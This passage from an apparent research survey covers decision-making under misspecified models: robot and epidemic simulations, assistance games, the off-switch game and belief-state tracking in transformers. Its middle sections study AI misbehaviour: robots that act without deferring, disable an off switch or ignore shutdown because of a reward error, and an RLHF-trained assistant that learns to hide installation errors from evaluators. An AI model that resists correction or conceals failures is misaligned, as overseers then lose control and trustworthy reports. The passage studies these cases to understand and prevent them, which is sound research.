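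Ross and colleagues tested overconfidence on RockSample, a standard problem in which a robot moves around a board with rocks on it. Their version has a 3×3 board and two rocks, each either good or bad. Sampling a good rock earns 10 and sampling a bad one loses 10. The robot can first check a rock from a distance, with a sensor that is less accurate the further away the rock is. The robot doesn't know how accurate the sensor is at each distance.

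In one test, the robot started with counts of 1 wrong reading and k correct readings at every distance, where k was 2, 4, 8 or 16. Its rewards approached the optimum within 100 episodes for every k. With k = 16, the robot initially assumed that only one reading in 17 was wrong. It made mistakes in the early episodes and took about 80 episodes to become nearly optimal.

Raising k makes the robot both more optimistic and slower to learn, so the test can't show which of the two caused the harm. Suppose the true accuracy at some distance is 0.7. Starting from counts of 1 and 16, the robot needs 24 readings to lower its estimate from 0.94 to 0.80, even if it finds out each time whether the reading was correct. With counts of 1/8 and 2, it would start with the same estimate but need only three.

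Another test used starting values scattered around the true accuracies by up to 0.25 in either direction. The size of the scatter made little difference. In every case, the average reward per episode was above 6.3 after 30 episodes, close to what a robot with the true model earns. Errors that average out to zero are much easier to recover from than errors that all point the same way, so a designer who is unsure of a sensor's accuracy can count on the easier recovery only if her guesses aren't biased.

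### An approximation that prevents learning

In the third problem, Follow, the error is in T. A robot has to stay close to one of two people, whom it can tell apart only by how they move. It earns 1 when it is in the same place as the person and loses 20 if the person gets three cells away. About 80% of the time, the robot sees where the person is. Its starting counts give the second person a 30% chance of moving east at each step, but the true figure is 80%. The absolute differences between the assumed and true probabilities add up to 0.6 for the first person and 1.0 for the second, out of a possible 2.

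Ross and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100 episodes, with at most ten steps per episode. The robot did best when it kept 16 combinations chosen to limit the error in value. With 64 combinations drawn at random, it did no better than it would have without learning. They took this as a sign that it needed many more random combinations.

The prior gave some probability to the true model, and the data were good enough to find it, but the random draws discarded what the robot had learned from the data. Each person is the target in about half of the episodes, so the robot can follow each for up to 500 steps, while the starting counts add up to only ten per person. If the robot knew whom it was following and saw every move, 500 steps would raise its estimate for the second person from 30% to about 79%.

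No approximation was best throughout. In RockSample, keeping the 16 most probable combinations worked better than limiting the error in value. After about 50 episodes, the robot performed as well as one given the true model.

### Ordinary and robust planners in an epidemic

A robust planner doesn't try to correct its model, so it should be judged by how much it raises costs when the model is right and how much it lowers them when the model is wrong. Nakao and colleagues measured both in a simulated flu season with two hidden states, epidemic and no epidemic. In each period, officials choose one of three levels of restrictions or an inspection, which controls the disease no better than the lowest level but shows more clearly whether there is an epidemic. During an epidemic, the cost per period is 100 at the lowest level and 25 at the strictest. Without an epidemic, these costs are 0 and 40.

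The error is in one transition probability, which determines how likely the strictest measures are to end an epidemic. Nakao and colleagues drew ten values for it, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The ordinary planner uses their average. The robust planner guards against any value no farther from the average than the most extreme of the ten, and the distributionally robust planner guards against distributions whose average deviation is no larger than that of the ten. The researchers simulated each planner 5,000 times in each of three worlds. The table gives the median total reward, with the 5th percentile in brackets.

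| Planner | Average value is correct | Worst distribution | Worst single value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −541 (−657) | −610 (−696) | −597 (−711) |
| Distributionally robust | −559 (−669) | −590 (−678) | −594 (−706) |
| Robust | −570 (−689) | −586 (−692) | −598 (−699) |

Compared with the ordinary planner, the distributionally robust planner loses 18 in the median when the average is correct and gains 20 against the worst distribution. Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely the designer thinks each case is. The robust planner loses 29 when the average is correct. Against the worst single value, the case it was designed for, its median is no better than the ordinary planner's, and it does better only in the bad runs, where it gains 12.

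Nakao and colleagues conclude that the robust planner does worse in the two worlds it wasn't designed for. Their figures don't fully support this, because the robust planner's median of −586 against the worst distribution is the best of the three. It leads the distributionally robust planner by about 4, with standard errors of around 1.

A related test made the effects of the lowest level of restrictions uncertain. The more uncertain these were, the sooner the planner paid for an inspection, even when it assigned a fairly low probability to an epidemic. This caution is sensible, and it costs less than imposing restrictions straight away.

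In this formulation, the agent may plan with the wrong numbers, but its belief stays correct because it learns the true T and O after each period. Nakao and colleagues tested how much this assumption matters by adding noise, with a standard deviation of up to 0.3, to one of the transition probabilities that the agent learns. The reward statistics changed by less than 2.5%, which they take to mean that the assumption is weak. However, the noise affected only one number, and the agent still learned all the observation probabilities exactly. An agent that never learns the true T and O could do much worse.

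### A camera that misleads at long range

An agent could also replace Bayes' rule with an update that needs less precise inputs. Drougard, Farges and colleagues tested such an update in *Qualitative Possibilistic Mixed-Observable MDPs* (2013). Their robot starts in a corner of a 10×10 grid, with a target in each of the two neighbouring corners, and has to find out which one is target A and go there. It photographs both targets at every step. Its reward is 100 minus the number of steps it takes, so it can earn at most 91, because each target is nine moves away.

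The Bayesian robot assumes that its image processing becomes more accurate as it approaches a target, from about 70% at the start to 100% on arrival. In the simulated world, this assumption is correct within four cells of the target. Beyond that, the true accuracy is below 50%, so the robot usually misidentifies the target.

The other robot grades each state by how possible it is, from 0 to 1, with at least one state at 1. To update, it takes the smaller of a state's current grade and the possibility of the observation in that state, then raises the highest result to 1. Under its model, a misreading has a possibility of 0.71 from nine cells away and 0.16 from two. Suppose the robot begins with both targets at 1, and a misleading photograph from the starting corner lowers the true target to 0.71. A correct photograph taken two cells from the wrong target then lowers that target to 0.16, and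 the true target returns to 1. A later misleading photograph from nine cells away changes nothing, because the robot already has more reliable evidence.

Bayes' rule has no such cut-off. It multiplies likelihoods, so enough weak readings will outweigh a strong one. If the true accuracy at long range is 20%, five looks from the starting corner typically leave the Bayesian robot with odds of more than 100 to 1 on the wrong target. It walks there, detects the error at close range, and sets off for the other target. On the way, it crosses an area far from both targets, where misleading photographs reverse its belief again.

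Drougard and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations per setting and found that the possibilistic robot lost less reward to the camera error than the Bayesian robot did. It also did better when both robots started with a strong belief in the wrong target. The Bayesian robot's reward rose again when the error rate at long range was very high, because it then went straight to the wrong target and, on arrival, became certain that the other target was A.

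A Bayesian robot with the correct O would do at least as well on average as one using the possibilistic update, because an optimal policy under the correct model is at least as good as any other way of using the same history. At a true accuracy of 20%, the correct O would even make the distant camera useful, because the robot would know how often the camera was wrong and reverse what it saw. Both photographs from a single look are wrong 64% of the time, and such a look would give the robot odds of 16 to 1 on the right target.

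Drougard and colleagues would reply that nobody knows the correct O, which is why they want an update that doesn't need it. But a cruder repair would probably be enough. A designer who distrusts distant photographs could set their accuracy to 50%. The robot would then ignore them, walk towards either target, and decide at close range. It would need nine moves if it approached the correct target first and about 20 otherwise, for an average reward of roughly 85. By the same arithmetic, a possibilistic robot that heads for whichever target looks more plausible will usually set off in the wrong direction and earn about 80. Drougard and colleagues did not test a Bayesian robot with either repair, so their experiment shows only that a possibilistic update can beat Bayes' rule with a bad O, not that it beats Bayes' rule with a cautious one.

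The possibilistic robot makes its own assumption, that closer photographs are more reliable. This was true in the simulation, but if glare had spoiled the close-range photographs, the robot would have trusted them and then ignored good ones from further away.

### An image classifier in place of O

A camera produces far too many possible images for anyone to write down the probability of each one in each state. Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, replace this part of O with an image classifier, a neural network that takes an image o and returns a probability f(s|o) for each state. By Bayes' rule,

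O(o|s) = f(s|o) Pr(o) / Pr(s)

Pr(o) is the same for every state, so it cancels when the agent normalises its belief. If Pr(s) is uniform, it cancels too, and the update becomes

b'(s') = f(s'|o) b̄(s') / Σₛ″ f(s″|o) b̄(s″)

where b̄ is the prediction, as before. The agent can combine this with an ordinary O for its other sensors, provided that their readings are independent of the image once the state is known. Schäfers and colleagues prove that the update is exact if the classifier's probabilities are exact and Pr(s) is uniform.

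The second condition is easy to violate. Suppose snow-covered traffic lights look the same whether they are red or green, and 80% of the training photographs of them are of red lights. A classifier that has learned these frequencies perfectly will return 0.8 for red. The update treats each such image as 4 to 1 evidence for red, and three in a row as 64 to 1, although the images carry no information about the colour. The designer can correct for this by dividing the classifier's output for each state by that state's frequency in the training data.

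Schäfers and colleagues add two safeguards for images that the classifier finds hard. Both use a measure of uncertainty, u, between 0 and 1, which the researchers usually compute by running the classifier several times with random parts of its network switched off and comparing the answers. The threshold method ignores the image if u is above 0.1. The weighting method ignores it if u is at least 0.5, and otherwise mixes the classifier's probabilities with a uniform distribution, which gets weight u. For example, if the classifier returns 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 for three colours and u is 0.3, the agent uses 0.73, 0.135 and 0.135. This reduces the evidence for the first colour over either of the others from 18:1 to about 5:1.

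They tested the method on three kinds of problem. In one, a car has to cross an intersection when the light isn't red and no ambulance is coming. In another, a robot finds its way around a 5×5 grid in which each cell shows photographs of a different species of flower. The table gives average rewards over 1,000 episodes with undamaged images.

| Agent | Intersection | Flower grid |
|---|---|---|
| Is told what the image shows | −3.32 | 57.8 |
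| Classifier in the belief update | −3.57 | 56.6 |
| Same, with weighting | −4.11 | 56.5 |
| Same, with threshold | −4.47 | 52.3 |
| Uses only the latest classification | −3.41 | 45.1 |
| Ignores images | −15.4 | 24.3 |

On the flower grid, where the classifier makes more mistakes, an agent that keeps a belief scores more than 11 points higher than one that trusts the latest image. The safeguards slightly reduce the reward at the intersection because they discard some good evidence. On the third problem, a slippery frozen lake, nearly all methods that use a classifier match the agent that is told what the image shows.

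Schäfers and colleagues next corrupted some of the images by turning random pixels black or white, until the classifier was right only about 40% of the time. In a second version, the corrupted images were pure noise. On the flower grid and the frozen lake, all three versions of the method still performed well. Until almost every image was corrupted, they beat the agent that ignores images. Performance fell further at the intersection. Schäfers and colleagues explain that the classifier there is often confidently wrong about noisy images, so its uncertainty score is low and the safeguards don't detect the problem. They had adjusted the classifier's confidence to match its accuracy beforehand, but the match did not carry over to the corrupted images.

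The problems also differ in how much evidence a classifier with 40% accuracy provides. With 25 flowers, a classifier that is right 40% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the rest gives evidence of 16 to 1 for its answer over any other flower. With three colours, the ratio is only 1.3 to 1. The classifier at the intersection should therefore have been close to undecided, so its confidence did more harm than on the flower grid. This difference also helps explain why the safeguards had mixed results. A stricter threshold improved rewards at the intersection when many images were noisy, but on the flower grid the agent did best with no safeguard, because even an uncertain classification ruled out most of the flowers.

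The test is somewhat easier than it looks, because Schäfers and colleagues also put corrupted images, in the same proportion, into the sample that the planner uses to predict its observations. The corruption was therefore new to the classifier but not to the planner. A car in its first snowstorm would have no snowy images in that sample and no estimate of how often they would occur.

A poor classifier does much less harm if the agent's model includes its error rates. *Optimal Sequential Decision-Making for Error Propagation Mitigation in Digital Twins* (Najafi and Mirzaei, 2026) simulates a controller that repairs faults in a digital twin, a software copy of a physical system. The classifier recognises one of the faults, a noisy sensor, only 21% of the time, and otherwise labels it as normal operation. The controller uses the classifier's measured error rates as its O. It earns 93.9 on average,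 compared with 99.4 for a controller that sees the true fault and 72.9 for a scoring rule that largely treats the labels as correct. The scoring rule also doesn't plan ahead, so its trust in the labels explains only part of the gap. Najafi and Mirzaei then vary the classifier's accuracy, but they solve the problem again for each value, so the controller's O is always right. Their results therefore don't show what happens if the classifier gets worse after the controller is installed.

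### Which errors the agents could correct

| Problem | Error | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger, RockSample | Accuracy of the sensor | The agent learned the accuracy, in about 80 episodes at worst |
| Follow | How two people move | The agent learned with one way of storing its belief, but not with random draws |
| Epidemic | One transition probability | The agent was told the true value after each period |
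| Two targets | Accuracy of the camera at long range | It remained, and the possibilistic update limited the damage |
| Damaged images | Confidence of the classifier | It remained, and the safeguards caught part of it |

In the simulations where agents learned, the experimenters had already given them a model with the right structure. The RockSample robot assumes that its sensor's accuracy depends only on distance and is the same for good and bad rocks, and both assumptions are true in the simulation. Suppose instead that, at the same distance, the sensor is right 90% of the time about one rock and 60% about the other. If the robot checks both equally often and learns which readings were correct, its estimate will settle at 75% for both. It will then trust the sensor too little on the first rock and too much on the second, however much more data it collects. Ross and colleagues did not test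 this kind of error.

None of these experiments gave the agent a wrong reward function R either, although in the tiger problem an agent with the wrong penalty for opening the tiger's door can lose nearly as much reward as one that badly overestimates how accurately it hears.

Small problems also make learning look easier. On a 3×3 board, the robot uses its sensor at every distance many times in 100 episodes, so few errors in its model can go unnoticed. Ross and colleagues still warn that they measured the error in the belief only along the paths the robot took, and that its model may be wrong about situations it has learned to avoid. A larger world has many more such situations.

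The experimenters also chose the errors themselves, usually to demonstrate a method designed to handle them. Drougard and colleagues made their camera worse than chance at long range, where the robot using their method gives the least weight to what it sees. Their simulation shows that such an error can trap a Bayesian robot in a loop, but it does not measure how often real cameras fail this way.

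## Inferring an unknown reward function from human behaviour

R is supposed to capture what a person wants, which a designer often can't write down. The agent can instead treat R as hidden, like the state, and infer it from what the person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalised this as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players have the same reward function, but only the human knows its parameter θ, which might be how much she prefers coffee to tea. The robot observes the state and her actions but not the rewards, so her behaviour is its only evidence about θ.

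If the human's way of choosing actions is fixed, the robot faces an ordinary POMDP. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), the human's actions are the observations, and a model of how she chooses them replaces O. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies for the human and the robot also reduces to a POMDP, with |S|·|Θ| hidden states, where Θ is the set of possible parameters. The robot needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ. Each action in this larger POMDP specifies what the human would do for every θ, so there are very many actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cuts the computation by an exponential factor without losing optimality, and drops the assumption that the human is rational.

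### A person's choices as observations

Write π(a|s,θ) for the probability that she takes action a. Since θ never changes, the update needs no prediction step:

b'(θ) = π(a|s,θ) b(θ) / Σ_θ″ π(a|s,θ″) b(θ″)

Suppose there are two candidate reward functions, "prefers coffee" and "prefers tea", and a person picks the drink she prefers with probability c. Each coffee she picks multiplies the odds on "prefers coffee" by c/(1−c), just as a sound does in the tiger problem. With c = 0.7 and an even prior, the robot's belief in "prefers coffee" rises to 0.70 after one coffee and 0.84 after two.

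Most work uses a model in which people make worse mistakes less often. A Boltzmann-rational (or noisily rational) person picks each option with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the option's value to her and β measures her rationality. If one of two options is better by D, she picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βD)). With β = 2, this probability is 0.98 when D = 2 and 0.73 when D = 0.5.

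Both models assume that she acts as if the robot weren't there, but she may do better by teaching it. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two items, and then a robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts with a uniform prior. If she makes two paperclips, which would be best if she were working alone, the robot infers that she prefers paperclips and makes 90, for a total value of 47.8. If she makes one of each, it infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, for a total value of 51.

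### When the model of the person is wrong

Suppose a robot assumes that a person choosing between two drinks picks her preferred one 95% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. Her first two choices agree 58% of the time. When they do, the robot is 99.7% sure of her preference but right only 84% of the time.

A longer record would reveal this error, as it would for the overconfident tiger agent, but not a bias. Someone who prefers tea but out of habit picks it only 30% of the time behaves exactly like someone who prefers coffee and picks it 70% of the time.

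The robot's candidates may also omit the true reward. Suppose she buys whichever drink is cheaper, and coffee was cheaper on 16 of the last 20 days. A robot that considers only "prefers coffee" and "prefers tea", with c = 0.85, gives odds of about a billion to one on coffee. As in Berk's theorem, the belief settles on the closest false candidate. That candidate predicts well, since the robot expects coffee on 85% of days and sees it on 80%. The mistake matters once the price of coffee doubles, because the robot keeps ordering it.

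*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies which errors in the human model still leave a learned reward that ranks all policies correctly. With the Boltzmann model, the ranking is still correct if β is wrong, but any other error can change it. With a model in which people always choose optimally, essentially any error can change the ranking.

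A robot can also go wrong by ignoring the possibility that a person's actions are meant to inform it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a human and a robot who each have one block left to add to a structure. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. A robot that assumes the human builds as if alone expects her to place her block at the side with probability 1 if the goal is shape A and ½ if it is shape B. Seeing her place it there therefore raises a prior b for shape A to only 2b/(1 + b). If b is below 1/3, this posterior is below ½, so the robot builds shape B wherever she places her block.

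Their remedy is a robot that assumes she chooses with its reaction in mind. Under that assumption, someone who wanted shape B would put her block on top, so the robot treats a block at the side as proof that she wants shape A. This works perfectly if people do signal in this way. If they don't, the robot builds the wrong shape whenever someone who wants B starts at the side. With b = 0.3, its error rate is then 35%, compared with 30% for the literal robot. The new robot therefore makes fewer errors if more than one person in seven signals.

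### The off-switch game

An agent that is unsure of the reward has a reason to let people correct it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot is considering an action without knowing its value to the human, U. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. A rational human allows the action only if U is at least 0. Waiting is then worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the value of acting or switching off. Information has non-negative value for the same reason. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

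Suppose the robot is 90% sure that U is 10 and thinks it is otherwise −10. Acting is worth 8 on average, and waiting for a rational human is worth 9. If she makes the right decision only 85% of the time, waiting is worth 7.5, so the robot acts. With these payoffs, the robot waits only while its confidence is below the accuracy it assumes she has. More generally, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with no uncertainty about U has reason to wait only if she is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that the robot must be uncertain to have reason to wait for a human who is not fully rational.

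A wrong model of her choices can therefore stop the robot from deferring. Suppose the robot has seen her make two casual choices, each with a 70% chance of being right, and both suggest the action is good. She is more careful with the off switch and uses it correctly 95% of the time. If the robot assumes that all her choices are 95% reliable, it becomes 99.7% confident that the action is good, so it acts without waiting for her. It should be only 84% confident, and at that level waiting is worth 7.9 and acting 6.9.

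The game has only one decision, and the off switch is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide for itself.

### Errors that remove the reason to defer

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that these results assume a correct prior and a correct reward function for each θ. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot compute the risky route's value as 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot then prefers the risky route whatever it believes about θ, so it ignores the human's orders. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50. This lowers her average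 payoff by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases can add to it.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot believes it shouldn't obey under any value of θ. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the command, the human can order the safe route and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But this fails if the robot can avoid the places where the command works. Giving it a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong. Giving it exactly the reward it would otherwise have received works if avoiding the command lowers its reward, but not if avoiding the command raises its reward even slightly.

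Carey's examples refute the idea that uncertainty about θ is enough by itself to make an agent accept shutdown, but they don't show how common such failures would be, because he chose the 10% error rate for illustration. He concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, separately verified module, rather than on the whole prior and reward function being right. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that maximising one expected reward can't guarantee every standard requirement for accepting correction, and proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, with safety first.

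*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) tested milder errors in simulation. At each step, a noisily rational human orders one of ten actions. Her reward is a weighted sum of the action's ten features, and the robot estimates the weights from her orders. With a correct model, a robot that acts on its estimates eventually does better than one that always obeys, because it learns to ignore her mistakes.

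A wrong β makes no difference to a robot that uses the weights that make the human's orders most probable, because it only multiplies every weight by the same factor. It can change what a fully Bayesian robot does, since β determines how much her orders count relative to the prior. A robot whose model includes irrelevant features obeys more than it should, but still does better than one that always obeys. If the model instead lacks relevant features, the robot obeys too little and may do worse than if it had always obeyed.

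### Repairs and their limits

Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. In the coffee example, adding the candidate "buys whichever is cheaper" would solve the problem, because it explains all 20 purchases instead of 16, which gives it odds of about a thousand to one over "prefers coffee". But someone has to think of that candidate, and Carey replies that no agent can reason about every possible reward function, so any practical list will leave some out.

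An agent might instead detect that none of its candidate reward functions fits. Milli and colleagues have the robot obey its first ten orders and check whether the weights estimated from each order alone would lead it to take the ordered action. If they often don't, the robot is probably missing features, so it keeps obeying. This improved its reward when features were missing and did not reduce it when none were.

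Carey describes a failure that such a test can't detect. A robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same, and always carries out the bad one. The robot predicts the human's orders perfectly, so it passes the test, but it then does harm at every step. The robot that believed its user preferred coffee would also pass a simple check of how often she bought it.

Another approach is to stop the belief from becoming too certain. If the robot assumes that her preference may switch with probability 0.05 before each choice, its prediction can never exceed 95%, for the same reason as with the tiger that moves. In the off-switch example, it would then keep deferring to anyone it thought was right more than 95% of the time. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior, and that extra uncertainty reduced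 that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. This approach also would not help in Carey's example, where the robot disobeys whatever it believes about θ.

### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

Even with a correct model and a rational human, an AI assistant may not defer to the human if each knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

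| Her system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best reply is to allow the code only on the new version, for an average of 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is optimal if she observes everything the assistant observes. If she observes only some of it, giving her more information can make the assistant ask less often. They cite *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) as showing that an assistant may have an incentive to tamper with what the human observes.

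The same problem affects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgements of their behaviour. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 and a failed one −5. If an evaluator sees a log without errors and is 80% sure the installation succeeded, she rates it at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. A failure therefore scores 7 if the assistant hides the errors and −5 if it doesn't. Standard RLHF treats the rating as a judgement of what happened, so it teaches the assistant to hide its failures.

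If the learner knows that she was 80% sure of success, it can use her ratings of 7 and −5 to solve 0.8x − 0.2 × 5 = 7 and recover the true value of success, x = 10. If it wrongly assumes that she was 50% sure, it gets 19. If she never rates a visible failure, the learner has one equation with two unknowns. Lang and colleagues characterise this ambiguity in general. It sometimes vanishes, but it can be large enough to allow arbitrarily bad policies.

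In practice, nobody can write down an evaluator's probability for everything that might have happened, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, model only which features the evaluator believes are present. In one well-known case, evaluators approved of a simulated robot hand that seemed to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. A learner that modelled this mistaken belief could attribute their approval to grasping. The belief model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it can represent every reward and every pattern of feedback that the true one allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Such a model is a version of the broader candidate set. Lang and Forré suggest building it from the internal representations of large AI models, but they haven't tested the idea.

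### From belief error to reward error

The learner may also be wrong about what happened. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci study a learner that estimates T and O, uses them to compute beliefs along recorded runs, and then fits a reward to people's preferences between runs. Let e_T and e_O be the errors in the parameters of T and O. With a correct prior, the expected distance between the learner's belief and the correct one after t steps is at most

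[(1 − Kᵗ)/(1 − K)] × F × [2e_O + (3 − 2δ(O)) e_T]

where K = (1 − δ(T))(4 − 3δ(O)) must be below 1, δ is the Dobrushin coefficient from the earlier theorems, and F limits the size of the features that define T and O. The last bracket separates the observation error from the transition error that each update adds, and the first describes how they propagate.

Errors in the learner's beliefs about the state distort the reward it infers. Suppose one run spends two more steps in a good state than another, and people prefer it 73% of the time. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, this preference rate gives log-odds of about 1, which implies a reward of 0.5 per step in the good state. If the learner wrongly believes the difference is four steps, it infers a reward of 0.25 per step. More comparisons would measure the preference rate more precisely, but the inferred reward would still be half the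 correct value.

Zolnouri and Cayci's bound on the error in the reward weights has the same structure. One term shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. The others come from belief error and from a penalty that stabilises the estimate, and more comparisons don't reduce them. With their choice of penalty, these terms shrink roughly with the square root of the belief error, so halving them requires cutting the belief error to about a quarter. The same pattern appears in their simulations, but the bound is very loose for long runs. With ten steps, and features and weights of length at most 1, it multiplies the sampling and belief-error terms by about 485 million.

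The theorem assumes that people's preferences follow the rewards expected under the correct belief, so it doesn't cover evaluators who are fooled by a clean log. Its condition on K also fails when the hidden state never changes, as with the still tiger. In an assistance game θ never changes, so the bound doesn't guarantee that a robot with a wrong model of human choice will keep its belief about θ close to the correct one.

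## Neural networks and language models as belief trackers

The agents in earlier sections are given T and O, or at least a list of states for which to estimate them. A neural network trained only to predict its next observation is given none of these, and its training data don't include the hidden states. There are still good reasons to expect such a network to compute something like a belief.

### Why good prediction requires a belief

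*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the reason with a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a 0 or a 1 picked at random. An observer who doesn't know where in the pattern the sequence began needs a belief over three positions. After seeing "0, 1", she is certain that R comes next. After seeing "1, 0", she thinks the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to come next. Her forecast for the next symbol is 50:50 in both cases, so a memory that stored only that forecast would not distinguish the two histories. But if the next symbol is 0, the one after it must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

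The same argument applies to any two histories that imply different futures. If a network's memory doesn't distinguish them, some later forecast will be worse than it could have been. A recurrent network carries a fixed-size memory from step to step, and to predict as well as possible, that memory must keep everything about the past that helps predict any future observation. A belief computed from the correct T and O contains exactly this information, plus any distinctions between states that never affect an observation.

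This determines what information the memory must contain, but the network may store the belief in any encoding that preserves that information. The requirement covers only information that affects future observations. In Baisero and Amato's corridor, where an agent can't see whether it is carrying a load, a network that learns only to predict observations need not remember the load.

Language models use a different kind of network, the transformer, which has access to the whole sequence at every step. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the argument about memory doesn't apply to it directly, because a transformer could work out each forecast from scratch, so they tested whether transformers represent beliefs.

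### Reading a belief from a transformer

Their main test process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) uses the same process to study how these representations change with scale. With the parameters listed in that paper, Mess3 resembles the tiger problem with three possible positions for the tiger. At each step the state stays the same with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05, and then the process emits the matching symbol with probability 0.85. Starting from an even belief, the probability of state A is 0.85 after one A symbol and 0.97 after two.

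Each possible belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Bayes' rule gives each of the three symbols its own map for updating the belief. Applying these maps repeatedly produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, which makes the prediction unusually specific.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from Mess3 and recorded the 64 numbers in its final layer at each position. They calculated the correct belief for every sequence from the known process, then used linear regression to map the 64 numbers to the belief. The mapped points closely reproduced the fractal. The map worked about as well when they fitted it to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle, so it could not have created the fractal by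 itself. The pattern also sharpened gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved.

On Mess3, however, the next-symbol probabilities determine the belief through a linear relation, so a network that represented only its own forecast would also pass the test. Better evidence comes from a process that emits two random bits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match. It has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same next-symbol forecast. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the beliefs they read from the network. Distances between the correct beliefs explained 95% of the variation in these measurements, while distances between next-symbol forecasts explained 31%. No single layer contained the whole belief for this process, so the regression had to use all the layers together.

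Optimal prediction doesn't require a linear encoding of the belief. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the two-bit problem perfectly without one. The finding that ordinary training produces a linear encoding is therefore empirical.

Their processes had at most five hidden states. The belief for ordinary language would have far more dimensions than any network, so a network would have to compress it. One way is to keep separate beliefs about separate things. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes follow-up work in which several hidden processes generate the data together, and a transformer learns one belief for each. Five independent three-state processes have 243 joint states, but five separate beliefs take ten numbers. The article also hides an eight-state variable in natural-looking text and finds that the model tracks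 the belief about it. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks also contain the geometry, which suggests that it comes from the prediction task rather than the transformer's design.

### Pretrained language models, and whether they use the belief

A linear map shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A researcher fitted the map using the correct answers, and the network itself may do nothing with that combination of numbers. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether their transformers carry out Bayesian updates.

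To test whether a model uses the belief it encodes, a researcher has to change that belief and see what happens to the predictions. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* with six open language models of up to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model a sequence of 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov process without retraining it. They used 40 processes, 30 of them newly designed and so unlikely to be in the models' training data. A model therefore had to infer both the process and its current state, like the Bayes-adaptive agent that learns T and O while it tracks the tiger.

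Prediction errors fell quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. From then on, a linear map recovered the correct belief with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the process and the model. When the researchers altered the part of the activations that encodes the belief, in ways meant to preserve its content, predictions stayed about as accurate, but substituting an unrelated belief made them much worse. This is good evidence that the models use the encoded belief to predict.

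The models are still imperfect trackers. On most processes, the main model predicted about as well as a rule based on only the last three to five letters. The activations often supported better predictions than the model made, so some of the information went unused. Although Balcells and colleagues had selected processes that these models predict well, the smallest model did no better on 10 of the 40 than a rule based on the last letter alone. These processes have no actions or rewards, so the experiments don't show whether a model would use such a belief to make decisions.

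### Training the update separately

A designer who needs an agent to base its decisions on a belief can build the belief update into the agent. In *The Wasserstein Believer*, Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2023) train an agent in a simulator that reveals the true state during training but not afterwards. The agent uses this training to learn T, O and R for a simplified set of hidden states. Another network takes the old belief, the action and the observation, and learns to output the belief that Bayes' rule would give under the learned T and O. The policy takes this belief as its input, but the reward does not affect how the belief network learns.

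Their first theorem limits the average difference between the value of a policy in the learned model and its value in the true environment:

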